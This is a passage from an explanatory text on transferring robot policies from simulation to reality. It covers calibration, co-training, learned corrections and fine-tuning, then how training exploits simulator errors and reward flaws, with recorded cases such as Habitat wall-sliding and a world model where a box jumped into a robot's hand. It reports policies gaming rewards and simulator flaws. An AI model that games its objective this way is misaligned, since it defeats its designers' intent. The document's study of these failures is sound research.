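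With no recordings and no variation, the policies averaged −771. Five recordings raised the average to about −420, ten to −344 and fifty only to −337, so the first ten accounted for 98 per cent of the improvement. Once the program had any recordings, varying the values made the policies worse. The widest range, 50 per cent either side of the estimate, lowered the average score by 165 to 198 points. Variation couldn't replace recordings either, since policies trained without them over a broad range that included the true mass and length averaged −749.

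This suggests measuring first, but the test was close to ideal for measurement because both pendulums obeyed the same equations, so one pair of values would have made the simulator exactly right. No choice of mass or length will reproduce a real robot's loose gears or soft tyres, and Rizvi and Tomar expect variation to be more useful there. They also don't mention giving their policies memory, which the Rubik's Cube hand apparently used to cope with wide ranges. The figure of ten recordings also depends on sensor noise. About five were enough with half the noise, and nearly fifty were needed with double the noise.

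The study also covers less than its title suggests. Varying a simulator takes no time on the real robot, so it leaves all twenty hours available for calibration. Further training and testing on the robot would use some of those hours, but the study includes neither.

### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Co-training means training one policy on simulated and real demonstrations together. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, tested it on a robot arm in a kitchen and a humanoid at a table:

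1. People steered the real robot through each task, 50 times for the arm and 20 for the humanoid.
2. The team built a loose simulated copy of each task, with the same robot, goal and kinds of object but different shapes and textures.
3. People demonstrated the task in simulation, and software multiplied their demonstrations into 10,000 for the arm and 1,000 for the humanoid, by the cut-and-move method described earlier.
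4. The program trained a policy on both sets by behavioural cloning.

Training minimises

α L_sim + (1 − α) L_real

where L_sim and L_real measure how badly the policy predicts the demonstrated actions in each set. In practice, α is the chance that the program draws its next training example from the simulated set.

The last column of the table shows policies also trained on a large, more general set of simulated kitchen demonstrations that were not designed for these real tasks.

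| Task | Robot | Real demonstrations only | Real and simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object from counter to sink | Arm | 44% | 72% |
| Move an object from counter to cabinet | Arm | 38% | 72% |
| Close a cabinet door | Arm | 10% | 100% |
| Move a cup | Humanoid | 65% | 85% |
| Put a milk carton on a shelf | Humanoid | 50% | 80% |
| Pour a ball from a cup | Humanoid | 65% | 90% |

Average success on the real robots rose from 45.3 to 83.2 per cent. Without the door, the gain falls from 38 percentage points to 27. Simulated data helped even when nobody had matched them to the task. Adding only the general collection to the real demonstrations raised success to roughly three-quarters.

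The comparison keeps the number of real demonstrations fixed, but co-training took more human effort. For each of the arm's tasks, people also gave 100 demonstrations in simulation, twice as many as on the real arm. Co-training therefore saves robot time more clearly than it saves people's time.

Success depends on the ratio of simulated to real examples in training. With 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations of moving the cup, the best policy drew 99 per cent of its examples from simulation (α) and succeeded 95 per cent of the time. At higher values of α, such as 99.9 per cent, which leaves one real example in every thousand instead of ten, success fell to as low as 60 per cent. *HyperSim* (2026) likewise sets α only slightly below 1. Camera position also mattered. When the simulated camera was not roughly where the real one was, success on the cup task fell from 95 to 70 per cent.

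In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied one task in more depth: pushing a T-shaped block to a target. The policy succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts with 10 real demonstrations, and in 10 of 20 with 50. Adding simulated demonstrations raised the number of successes to 14 and 19, respectively. With 150 real demonstrations and no simulated ones, the policy succeeded in all 20 attempts.

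Wei and colleagues also tried training first on simulated data and then only on the same real demonstrations, but mixing the two from the start worked better. This is probably the most useful result for a team with few real demonstrations, since choosing between the two methods requires no extra robot time.

More simulated data improved performance only up to a limit, and raising that limit required more real data. In a version of the experiment where a second simulator stood in for reality, doubling the "real" demonstrations cut the error in the policy's actions by about a third, while doubling the simulated ones cut it by 18 per cent. At those rates, quadrupling the simulated data reduces error about as much as doubling the real data. These figures come from one task, and the ratio may be very different for others.

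### Learning a correction from real motion

Real recordings can also improve the simulator, beyond what system identification achieves by fitting its parameters. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, describe step by step how the humanoid correction mentioned in the previous section works:

1. A policy learns in simulation to imitate movements taken from videos of people.
2. The real robot runs the policy while a motion-capture system records its position and movement.
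3. The program puts the simulated robot in a recorded state and repeats the recorded action. A network learns to adjust that action so that the simulated robot ends up where the real one did.
4. The policy trains further in the corrected simulator.
5. The real robot runs the new policy without the correction, because its motors already behave like real motors.

In symbols, the corrected simulator computes

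sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ + Δ(sₜ, aₜ))

where f is the original simulator and Δ is the learned adjustment. If the simulated legs are too strong, Δ learns to weaken the commands to them, and a policy that used to jump easily in simulation has to learn to jump with less force.

On the real robot, ASAP reduced the average position error from 61 to 50 millimetres for a kick, and from 159 to 112 for a basketball celebration that wasn't in the recordings. The hardware tests compared ASAP only with the uncorrected policy, so they don't show that it beats ordinary system identification on a real robot. ASAP did beat system identification in a test between two simulators. After replaying one second of motion, the error was 81 millimetres with no correction, 78 with parameters fitted by system identification and 38 with ASAP.

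Collecting this data damaged robots, so a budget for such work has to cover repairs as well as robot time. A correction for all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recordings, but the jumps and kicks overheated the motors, and two robots broke. The team settled for 100 recordings and corrected only the four ankle joints.

Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-UAN*, needed only 6.5 minutes of ordinary walking and no motion capture. They had to start each replay with the right forces under the feet, because raising the robot by 2 millimetres in their simulator halves the force from the ground. A network trained on a replay that started with the wrong forces would learn to correct those forces instead of the motors. They therefore trained another network, in simulation, to estimate from the joint and motion sensors how far each simulated foot should sink into the ground.

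The correction learned from walking also helped with other movements. A real humanoid ran at the same speeds with 20 per cent less motor torque, and its error in applying a requested pulling force fell by about 43 per cent. A policy trained in the corrected simulator to jump higher landed safely, while one trained in the uncorrected simulator failed on landing.

Only the policies from the uncorrected simulator trained with randomised robot parameters, which complicates the comparison. Randomisation tends to make policies cautious, so dropping it may account for some of the saving in torque. The result still agrees with the pendulum study, because good measurements let the team leave out that part of the randomisation. The team kept varying the ground, its friction and random pushes, which a motor correction can't predict.

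Other groups are trying to make corrections more precise or easier to obtain. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a correction that adjusts motor torques 1,000 times a second, so it can capture effects too fast for one applied only when the policy acts. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) criticizes ASAP for depending on data from the particular hardware and proposes a method that doesn't need it.

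### Working out the conditions while moving

A correction learned in May may be wrong by November, when the tyres have worn and the pavement is wet. Rapid motor adaptation, introduced by Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, handles such changes while the robot is moving. During training, the simulator knows the true conditions, such as the load and the terrain, and a network compresses them into a short list of numbers, z. The base policy learns to walk using z. A second network, the adaptation module, then learns to estimate z from the robot's recent movements and commands by minimising

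|ẑ − z|²

where ẑ is its estimate. On the real robot nobody knows z, so the base policy uses ẑ.

If the robot's legs move less than usual for the same command, ẑ changes and the policy makes the legs push harder. The module doesn't need to distinguish a heavy load from a weak battery, as long as both call for the same response. Kumar and colleagues trained everything in simulation, and a real four-legged A1 robot then crossed rocks, sand, stairs and long vegetation with no calibration or further training.

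Later systems often leave out the separate module. In one that He and Xu describe, a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, takes the history of observations and actions as input. It controlled a two-legged Digit robot as it walked outdoors and coped with disturbances, without any change to the network's weights. *TAM* (2026) applies the idea to robot arms, with a module that adjusts the motor torques based on recent movements so that an imperfect arm moves like the ideal one in the simulator. The module learns from pairs of simulated arms, one ideal and one altered, so a new task doesn't require new real recordings.

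These methods use no robot time before deployment, but they can only recognise kinds of variation that training included. They also need evidence from movement. While a delivery robot rolls gently, its sensor readings are much the same on wet leaves as on dry paving, and the difference shows only when it brakes. If it then takes half a second to adapt at 1.5 metres a second, it travels 75 centimetres in that time. A short test brake well before the kerb would provide the evidence earlier.

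### Fine-tuning on the robot

Fine-tuning continues the policy's training on the real machine. The robot attempts the task, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the policy's weights. This can correct errors that nobody has identified, because the robot is practicing under real physics.

Starting from simulation greatly reduces the real-robot time needed for training. He and Xu note that after 5,000 real grasps, the RCAN system from the previous section did about as well as QT-Opt, which was trained on 580,000 real grasp attempts. If a grasp takes ten seconds, RCAN needed 14 hours of continuous work and QT-Opt needed 67 days.

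Fine-tuning still has the usual drawbacks of practising on a real machine, and the policy can lose old skills while learning new ones. He and Xu describe several remedies. SERL uses human demonstrations in training, and its successor HIL-SERL adds human corrections. Policy Decorator leaves the original policy unchanged and trains a second one that only adds adjustments to the original's actions.

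### Dividing the twenty hours

None of these experiments compares all the uses on one robot, so how to divide the robot time among them is still a matter of judgement. Calibration should come first, because it is quick and every later step depends on it. The pendulum results suggest ending calibration as soon as extra recordings no longer improve the simulator's predictions.

A few slow trial runs can then show how to spend the next hours of robot time. If the robot moves differently from its simulated copy under the same commands, more recordings of its motion will help, and a learned correction can also use the calibration recordings. If it moves correctly but makes poor decisions, such as stopping at harmless shadows, the time is better spent collecting demonstrations for co-training. Fine-tuning makes most sense for a final step that is hard to simulate and safe to repeat, such as docking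 with a charger.

The makers should also reserve some hours for a final test on streets they haven't used for calibration or training. Once they have retrained the policy to fix a failure on a street, that street is no longer an independent test.

### Should robots learn mainly from the real world?

Some roboticists think it is wrong to start with simulation. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, argues this in his 2025 essay "Sporks of AGI". A spork is a poor spoon and a poor fork, and Levine sees simulation, videos of people and hand-held grippers as similar compromises. He calls the data they produce surrogate data.

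Levine argues that surrogate data become less useful as models improve. These data help a robot only where the same behaviour works in both the surrogate and real settings and the model treats the two as alike. A more capable model is better at telling them apart, so there are fewer such cases. Engineers can hide the differences, for example by making simulated and real images look the same, but this also withholds information the model could use. Levine therefore accepts surrogate data as a supplement to real robot data but not as a substitute.

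Physical Intelligence puts real-world deployment first and uses reinforcement learning from experience to go beyond imitation, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. Levine told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that once robots are useful enough to deploy, they can collect experience at work and improve from it, which would make the shortage of real data temporary.

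A well-known failure of simulation supports this side. He and Xu recount that a navigation policy called DD-PPO became almost perfect in simulation after 2.5 billion frames but did not transfer to the real world, and they credit later progress to real data from many kinds of robot. They also cite a study in which success in new places depended mainly on how many different places and objects the demonstrations covered. In one afternoon, four people collected enough varied demonstrations for about 90 per cent success in unfamiliar surroundings. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, some of them at Physical Intelligence, found that human videos improved robot policies only once the robot data were large and varied enough, which fits the idea that such videos supplement robot data.

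Researchers who train in simulation, such as Aljalbout and colleagues, reply that real data are slow and costly to collect. Google needed 13 robots and 17 months to gather about 130,000 demonstrations for its RT-1 model. Learning by trial and error is harder still on real machines, as Levine himself admitted in a 2023 interview with the AI company Imbue. He said a robot left to practise washing dishes at home would probably break the window, the dishes and then itself.

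Their best evidence comes from walking and flying, where policies trained largely in simulation crossed rough ground and beat champion drone pilots. In navigation, DD-PPO failed, but the Spot robot trained with crude physics and the delivery robot trained in streets rebuilt from videos, both described earlier, usually reached their goals in real places.

A block-pushing experiment by Wei and colleagues, published a few months before Levine's essay, bears directly on its argument. They trained small classifiers on the internal activity of successful co-trained policies. The classifiers distinguished simulated from real scenes 74 to 93 per cent of the time using only the last layer, so the policies had learned to separate the two. When the two settings had different physics, making their images identical lowered success, and adding a label that identified the setting restored it.

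But the policies still gained from simulated data. In the real world they mostly followed the real demonstrations, and drew on the simulated ones in situations that the real ones didn't cover. A model can therefore distinguish simulation from reality and still learn from the simulation. This weakens Levine's argument that the benefit shrinks as models get better at telling the two apart, though it supports his conclusion that simulation works best as a supplement.

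The experiment used small networks and one task, so it doesn't show what happens at a much larger scale. The benefit disappeared at 150 real demonstrations, when the policy no longer failed. Maddukuri and colleagues still found a benefit with 400 real demonstrations of a more varied task, but that is far fewer than RT-1's 130,000.

For tasks such as folding laundry, Levine's position looks strong, because simulators handle cloth badly and a failed attempt does little harm. It is weaker for walking, where a physics engine is fairly accurate and falls are expensive. The delivery robot needs both real and simulated data. If a hundred robots work eight hours a day under remote control, the company records 800 hours of real driving daily, compared with the twenty hours it had in total before launch. Those recordings will contain plenty of parked vans and wet leaves, but the company will still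 need simulation for the rare dangers.

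## Why training finds and uses the simulator's errors

A policy trained in simulation can fail on a real street because the street contains something that the training worlds lacked. For example, the delivery robot that slid off a kerb on wet leaves had practised only on dry paving. Its simulated score was accurate for dry paving but a poor predictor of how it would perform on leaves.

Another kind of failure starts with a simulator error that helps the robot. Suppose one railing in a scanned street has a hole in its collision mesh. A simulated robot can drive through the hole and shorten its route by ten metres, so training reinforces driving at the railing. The real robot then hits a steel bar. This is simulator exploitation, which means earning reward by relying on a feature of the simulation that doesn't exist in reality. Failures caused by unfamiliar conditions happen by chance, but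 training selects for this behaviour because it increases reward.

The two can overlap. Suppose the real street has leaves on it all year, but engineers gave its simulated copy the friction of dry paving. Late braking was then rewarded only because of that error, so the same slide off the kerb also counts as exploitation.

### How far a small error can distort a score

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits the error in the simulated score of one fixed policy. It measures the simulator's own error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to the same event. If the chance that a pedestrian steps off the kerb in the next tenth of a second is 2.1 per cent in reality and 2.0 per cent in the simulator, and everything else matches, the total variation is 0.001.

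Let e be the largest total variation for any state and action. If the rewards are the same in both worlds and lie between 0 and R_max, the performance gap G defined earlier obeys

G(π) ≤ γ e R_max / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the number of steps at which something can go wrong, and the other reflects how much later reward one wrong step can affect. With γ at 0.99 and R_max at 1, a policy can collect at most 100 points, so scores can't differ by more than that. An e of 0.001 then allows a gap of 9.9 points, while an e of 0.01 allows a gap of 99, which is almost no use to engineers.

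Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the classical formula counts some errors more than once. It adds a fresh e at every step, even for runs in which simulation and reality have already parted. With e at 0.01, that adds up to 100 per cent after 100 steps, although at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, of the probability is still shared. Their corrected limit, for an R_max of 1, is

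1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e))

which gives 9.0 points for an e of 0.001 and about 50 for an e of 0.01. No smaller limit is possible without further assumptions, because a simple case reaches it. Suppose the simulated robot always stays on the pavement and earns a point per step, while the real one has a one in a hundred chance at each step of dropping into the gutter, where it earns nothing more. The policy scores 100 in simulation and about 50 in reality.

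Total variation is an awkward measure for robots because it ignores distance. A simulator that always puts the robot one millimetre from where it really ends up has an e of 1, the worst possible value. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, measure errors as distances instead, but their limit on the gap applies only if small differences don't grow too quickly from step to step. A kerb breaks that condition, since a one-centimetre difference in position can decide whether a wheel drops fifteen centimetres. They also checked their limit on 525 artificial problems, and in the median case the true gap was about 1/65 of the limit. A fixed policy may therefore do much better than these worst cases, but training changes the policy.

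### Picking the best of a thousand

Suppose 1,000 policies each succeed 50 per cent of the time on a real street, and their simulated scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, by the formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The policy with the highest simulated score will therefore appear to succeed about 66 per cent of the time, but it will still succeed only 50 per cent of the time on the real street.

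Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this disappointment occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. Choosing by score can still be worthwhile. If the policies' real success rates also vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's score will be about 73 per cent and its real success rate about 61 per cent, which is well above average. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which here means moving each score halfway towards the average.

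The same bias affects domain randomisation. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it the simulation optimisation bias and define it as

E[max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ)] − max over θ of E[J(θ, ξ)]

where Ĵₙ is the policy's average score in n simulators drawn at random, and J(θ, ξ) is its score in a simulator with parameters ξ. The bias is never negative, because a policy can suit the n simulators that the program happened to draw. If all of them had dry paving, late braking looks better than it is. On average, the bias stays the same or shrinks as n grows.

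### From luck to steering

Luck alone can raise the best apparent score only so far. Searching a million policies instead of a thousand raises it from 66 to about 74 per cent, and retesting the winner with new random numbers reveals that its score was inflated. Retesting does not reveal gains from a simulator error, such as a hole in a railing, because the error is still there on the second test.

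Reinforcement learning can use such a lasting error systematically. Write B(π) for the amount by which the simulator overestimates a policy, so that J_sim = J_real + B. Training changes the policy in the direction that raises J_sim fastest, and that direction is

∇J_sim = ∇J_real + ∇B

Training therefore raises real performance, the overestimate, or both, and the simulated score alone can't show which.

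Timor and colleagues prove a version of this for errors in the reward. If the errors are random, drawn fresh each time, and average zero, the direction of training is still correct on average, and the extra scatter they cause shrinks as the program averages over more runs. A systematic error changes the direction no matter how many runs the program uses. Training with 4,096 robots at once therefore reduces the scatter but makes the program follow the systematic error more precisely.

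Suppose the simulated robots at first drive at the hole once in every thousand times they pass it. Doing so brings more reward than the critic predicted, so the program makes it more likely. Under the clipping rule described earlier, the program has no incentive to raise the probability by more than 20 per cent per update. If each update raises it by that much, the robots will drive through the hole nearly every time after about 38 updates, out of the 1,500 in ANYmal's training.

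High average accuracy does little to stop a policy from exploiting a simulator's errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail at one crucial transition that a policy learns to revisit. They also prove that finding the policy that best exposes a model's errors is a reinforcement learning problem, with the error at each step as the reward. The algorithm that trains a robot to drive could therefore also be used to search for faults in the simulator.

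Ordinary training mainly finds the simulator errors that increase the robot's reward. If the simulator blocks a doorway that is open in reality, the robot bumps into it a few times and then goes elsewhere, so the only harm is a missed route. The finished policy therefore tends to depend on errors that raise its reward and to avoid the others. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes the same problem in learned world models, where events hallucinated by the network can distort the reward.

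### What the 2026 theorem proves

In May 2026, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, proved that some degree of exploitability is almost unavoidable. They compare two transition models, here the simulator and reality, that share the same states, actions, rewards and discount factor. The pair is exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

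J_sim(π) > J_sim(π′) and J_real(π′) > J_real(π)

Exploitation here means that, of two policies, the one that performs better in simulation performs worse in reality. This is broader than the everyday idea of exploitation because the policy doesn't have to use a specific flaw in the simulator, such as a hole in a railing.

Two transition models are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the set in the same order, and a model is trivial if every policy gets the same score in it. The main result is that every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent models is exploitable if the set of policies contains an open subset. This means that the set includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

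The proof compares the small change to a policy that raises its simulated score fastest with the one that raises its real score fastest. If these point in different directions, some other small change raises one score and lowers the other. Taking one step in that direction from the original policy, and one step in the opposite direction, gives the two policies in the definition. If they point in the same direction everywhere in the open subset, it follows algebraically that they do so for all policies, and the two models are equivalent.

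The problem remains even if we consider only good policies. The result also holds among policies whose scores are within any fixed distance of the best, and among those that nearly always choose the same action in a given state.

The theorem implies that even a very accurate simulator will rank some policies incorrectly, unless its remaining errors don't affect the ranking. This exception makes the paper's title a little too strong. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that gets the static wrong is imperfect, but it still scores every policy correctly if the static affects neither the robot's movements nor its reward.

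The theorem also does not show that training will find a reversed pair, or that the reversal will matter. A simulator that misranks two almost identical policies by a thousandth of a point is exploitable by this definition but harmless in practice. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, and policies with access to the whole state, and neither assumption holds for a delivery robot. A policy stored as a table, with a separate probability for every action in every state, satisfies the open-subset condition, but a neural network may not, because changing one of its weights alters its behaviour in many states.

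To deal with the size of reversals, Bhamidipaty and colleagues call a pair ε-exploitable if both score differences in the definition exceed ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that this can't happen as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/e)]

If e is 0.001 and the tolerance is one point, H is about 33 steps, or 3.3 seconds for the delivery robot. A simulator ten times as accurate extends H only to 101 steps, because H grows roughly with the square root of accuracy.

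The formula can't be improved in general, but it often overstates how large a reversal can be. In two exploitable examples with a maximum score of 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35 points, while the formula could rule out only those above 8.79 and 8.52. Engineers also can't calculate H for a real street, because they don't know e. Still, the result supports keeping practice runs in a learned model short, a common practice that *World Models* (2026) describes.

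### When the goal is wrong instead of the world

In reward hacking, the policy earns a high reward in a way its makers didn't want, because the reward leaves something out or gives it the wrong weight. An example is the robot that squeezed past pedestrians because the penalty for a collision was only 40 points. A perfect simulator would not have prevented this, since squeezing past earns the same reward on a real pavement.

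| Failure | What is wrong | What the delivery robot does | Effect of more training in the same worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions | The training worlds leave something out | Brakes too late on leaves | Little, because the leaves are still missing |
| Simulator exploitation | The simulated world responds wrongly, in the policy's favour | Drives at a railing with a hole in its mesh | Often makes it worse |
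| Reward hacking | The reward doesn't match what the makers want | Squeezes past pedestrians | Often makes it worse, even in a perfect simulator |

Exploitation is mathematically similar to reward hacking. Replacing the two transition models in the definition of exploitation with two reward functions gives a definition of reward hacking, and the 2026 theorem covers both. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also show that if a simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, some incorrect reward would also reverse them in the real world. The converse doesn't always hold. In one of their examples, every possible transition model ranks three policies in the same order, but a wrong reward could still reverse them.

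Research on reward hacking suggests how the harm might develop during training. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on incorrect rewards in small artificial worlds and increased the strength of the optimisation. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true score rose at first and then fell while the incorrect one kept improving. If simulator errors behave similarly, a policy can get worse on the real street while its simulated score is still rising. About four-fifths of the experiments had no such fall, so this outcome is far from certain.

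### Would a larger or more realistic simulator help?

More realism should help, because training can't exploit a hole in a railing once it has been repaired, and a lower e tightens every limit above. A larger simulation can help too. If one scanned street in a thousand has a hole in its railing, a general habit of driving at railings works in that street and fails in the other 999, so training discourages it. Muratore and colleagues' result supports training in many varied worlds, provided that the real world resembles a draw from the same collection.

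However, a larger copy also contains more errors. If it had one usable hole per square kilometre, a copy of the world's built-up land would contain about 800,000. A policy with a camera could learn to recognise some of those places and use the holes only there. Larger simulators also tend to be used for more training, which searches for errors more thoroughly.

Dann and colleagues argue that no amount of data makes a learned simulator a perfect digital twin, and that pursuing one wastes the model's limited capacity. They propose improving accuracy where it affects policies' scores, by repeatedly searching for policies that expose large errors and collecting data where those errors occur. In their experiments on continuous control tasks, this cut prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. *World Models* similarly notes that a model can preserve rich visual detail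 while missing what determines the reward, so better predictions don't always produce better policies.

Realism can even hinder learning. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, explain that when a heavy humanoid tries random movements in an accurate simulator, its motors quickly reach their limits, so the robot learns little from those movements. They first trained a policy for the Apollo humanoid in a simplified simulator without joint friction, delays or torque limits. A second policy then learned to imitate the resulting motion in a simulator that engineers had checked against the hardware, and this second policy ran on the real robot without further training.

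The first simulator is easy to exploit because the robot in it can use impossible strength. But the second policy has to reproduce the motion with realistic motors, so a trick that depends on that strength should fail. The team gives no success rate for the real robot. If the method works as described, realism matters most in the last simulator used before the real robot.

Whether a larger simulator reduces exploitation probably depends on how many errors its training worlds share. Holes in railings differ from scan to scan, so the policy gains less from exploiting any one of them as streets are added. An error in the physics engine is present in every street, so adding streets only gives the policy more practice at exploiting it. An Earth-sized simulator with a single engine would have enormously varied streets but the same contact physics everywhere, so running its existing streets on a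 second engine might do more to prevent exploitation than scanning another thousand.

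## Recorded cases of exploited simulators, and how to detect and fix them

The hole in the railing is an invented example, but researchers have recorded many real exploits. One of the best-documented cases involving a physical robot comes from Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. By 2019, navigation policies trained in Habitat had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls.

### Sliding along walls in Habitat

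The task was to reach a point in an unfamiliar building, given its distance and direction. At each step, the policy could move the robot 25 centimetres forward, turn it or stop. If a forward step hit an obstacle, Habitat slid the robot along the obstacle instead of halting it. Video games do this so that players can steer smoothly, and several other simulators did the same.

Sliding also improved the robot's score for efficiency. Habitat used a measure called success weighted by path length, or SPL, which for one attempt is

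S × l / max(p, l)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, l is the length of the shortest path, and p is the length of the path the robot took. Habitat measured p by drawing a straight line from the start to the end of each step. If a step took the robot 12 centimetres along a wall and 9 centimetres round its corner, the line would cut through the wall and count as 15 centimetres instead of 21.

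In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested navigation policies on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot that stops when its bump sensors touch something. They set up tall cardboard obstacles in three arrangements in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres, and scanned each arrangement to make a copy in Habitat. They then ran nine policies, all trained in scans of other buildings, on the same journeys in the room and in its copies. The real robot's 405 runs took 40.5 hours.

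The team first used the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public competition held entirely in simulation. All but one of the policies then succeeded almost every time in the simulated copy, but their real success rates varied widely. The sim-vs-real correlation, which is close to 1 when simulated scores track real ones and close to 0 when they don't, was 0.18 for success and 0.603 for SPL.

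The team then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The correlation was highest with no sliding and no random error, at 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL. With those settings, the simulator put five of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order by SPL, down from nine. These results probably overstate the corrected simulator's accuracy slightly, because the team chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies in the same room. With only nine policies, the correlations are also imprecise, and a standard formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.97 for the 0.844.

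Correcting the test made it a better predictor but didn't change the policies, three of which had trained with sliding on. The table compares the average SPL of those three with that of the other six, using Kadian and colleagues' results for each policy.

| How the policies trained | Real room | Copy of the room, sliding on | Copy of the room, sliding off | Simulated homes and offices, sliding on | Simulated homes and offices, sliding off |
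|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding, no random error (3 policies) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Without sliding, with random error (6 policies) | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

Switching sliding off in the furnished homes and offices cut scores by 44 per cent for the policies trained with it and by just over a quarter for the others. This is good evidence that the first group relied on sliding more. Yet the first group did slightly better in the real room. These averages don't show the disastrous real-world failure that Kadian and colleagues attribute to policies that exploit sliding. A room with a few cardboard boxes may offer less to slide around than a furnished home. The two groups also trained with different amounts of random error, so we can't tell how sliding alone affected real performance.

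The organisers of the 2020 Habitat Challenge switched sliding off because of these findings (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, *ObjectNav Revisited*, 2020), so competitors could no longer win by exploiting it.

### Free energy from physics engines

Simulated creatures were exploiting physics engines long before Habitat existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who breed digital creatures and programs, much as evolutionary roboticists bred controllers in the 1990s.

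Karl Sims, whose work on virtual creatures dates from 1994, bred bodies made of connected blocks to swim. Some of them twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at impossible speeds. His engine used the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each time step. The resulting errors are small for slow movements but grow rapidly for fast ones. A weight bouncing on a spring shows why. Under the simplest version of the Euler method, its energy is multiplied at every step by

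1 + (2πfh)²

where f is the number of bounces per second and h is the time step. With a step of 10 milliseconds, a weight that bounces once every two seconds gains about 10 per cent in energy over a second. One that bounces five times a second gains about 10 per cent at every step, so after a second it has about 12,000 times the energy it started with. Real springs and limbs don't gain energy this way. A breeding program that rewards speed will therefore tend to select creatures that twitch.

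Nick Cheney and colleagues found a similar source of energy while breeding soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, whose undersides sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes carried them quickly across the ground. The team fixed this by adding damping at the ground, raising the minimum size of a robot and changing how the simulator chose the time step.

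In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control programs for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but programs that seemed nearly perfect appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that it exceeded the largest number the simulator could store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

Some famous stories from the same collection are about badly chosen rewards. When Sims rewarded average speed over the ground, his creatures evolved to be tall and fall over. A tall body would fall the same way in the real world, so a perfect simulator would not have prevented this.

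### The box that jumped into the robot's hand

Policies can exploit learned world models too. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. The policy practised entirely inside a video world model trained on recordings of the real robot. Another network supplied the reward by judging the generated pictures.

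The policy exploited the simulator in at least two ways. In one, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the box moved towards the hand while the hand stayed at a distance. The first exploit may have arisen because a hand in that pose usually held a box in the recordings, so the model learned to draw one there.

The team then ran the cheating policy on the real robot, where the box stayed where it was, and added those recordings to the training data. It did this seven times, collecting between 11 minutes and an hour of data each time, which added 4.4 hours to the original 16.5. After each round, the team trained the world model further on all the data collected so far and trained a new reward network. In the published examples from the corrected model, the box no longer moves by itself.

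The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 attempts on the real robot. A policy trained by behavioural cloning succeeded in 7, but the difference is not meaningful with so few attempts. A policy trained in the same world model with proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm used for ANYmal, succeeded in only 1. It had also learned more slowly inside the model, so its failures may not be due to exploitation. There is no comparison of the robot's success rates before and after the seven rounds, which would have been the most useful one. The experiment therefore shows that real data can remove particular exploits from a world model, but not how much this improves the robot's performance.

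### Exploits that didn't spoil the policy

An exploit inside a world model doesn't always ruin the policy on the real robot. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) found this while studying what data a world model needs. They let a robot arm play with objects for 30 hours, sometimes overnight without supervision. One AI model suggested tasks based on what was on the table, and another attempted them. The attempts included many slips, collisions and missed grasps, which human demonstrations rarely contain.

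These failures made the world model more accurate. Models trained only on human demonstrations tended to predict success when the real attempt had failed, an error that a policy can exploit. The team then used reinforcement learning inside the world models to improve policies for two tasks, taking a carrot out of a bowl and folding a towel. Each starting policy had learned from at most ten demonstrations. Training in the model built from play data raised success on the real robot by up to 65 per cent. The team tested each version in 20 real trials.

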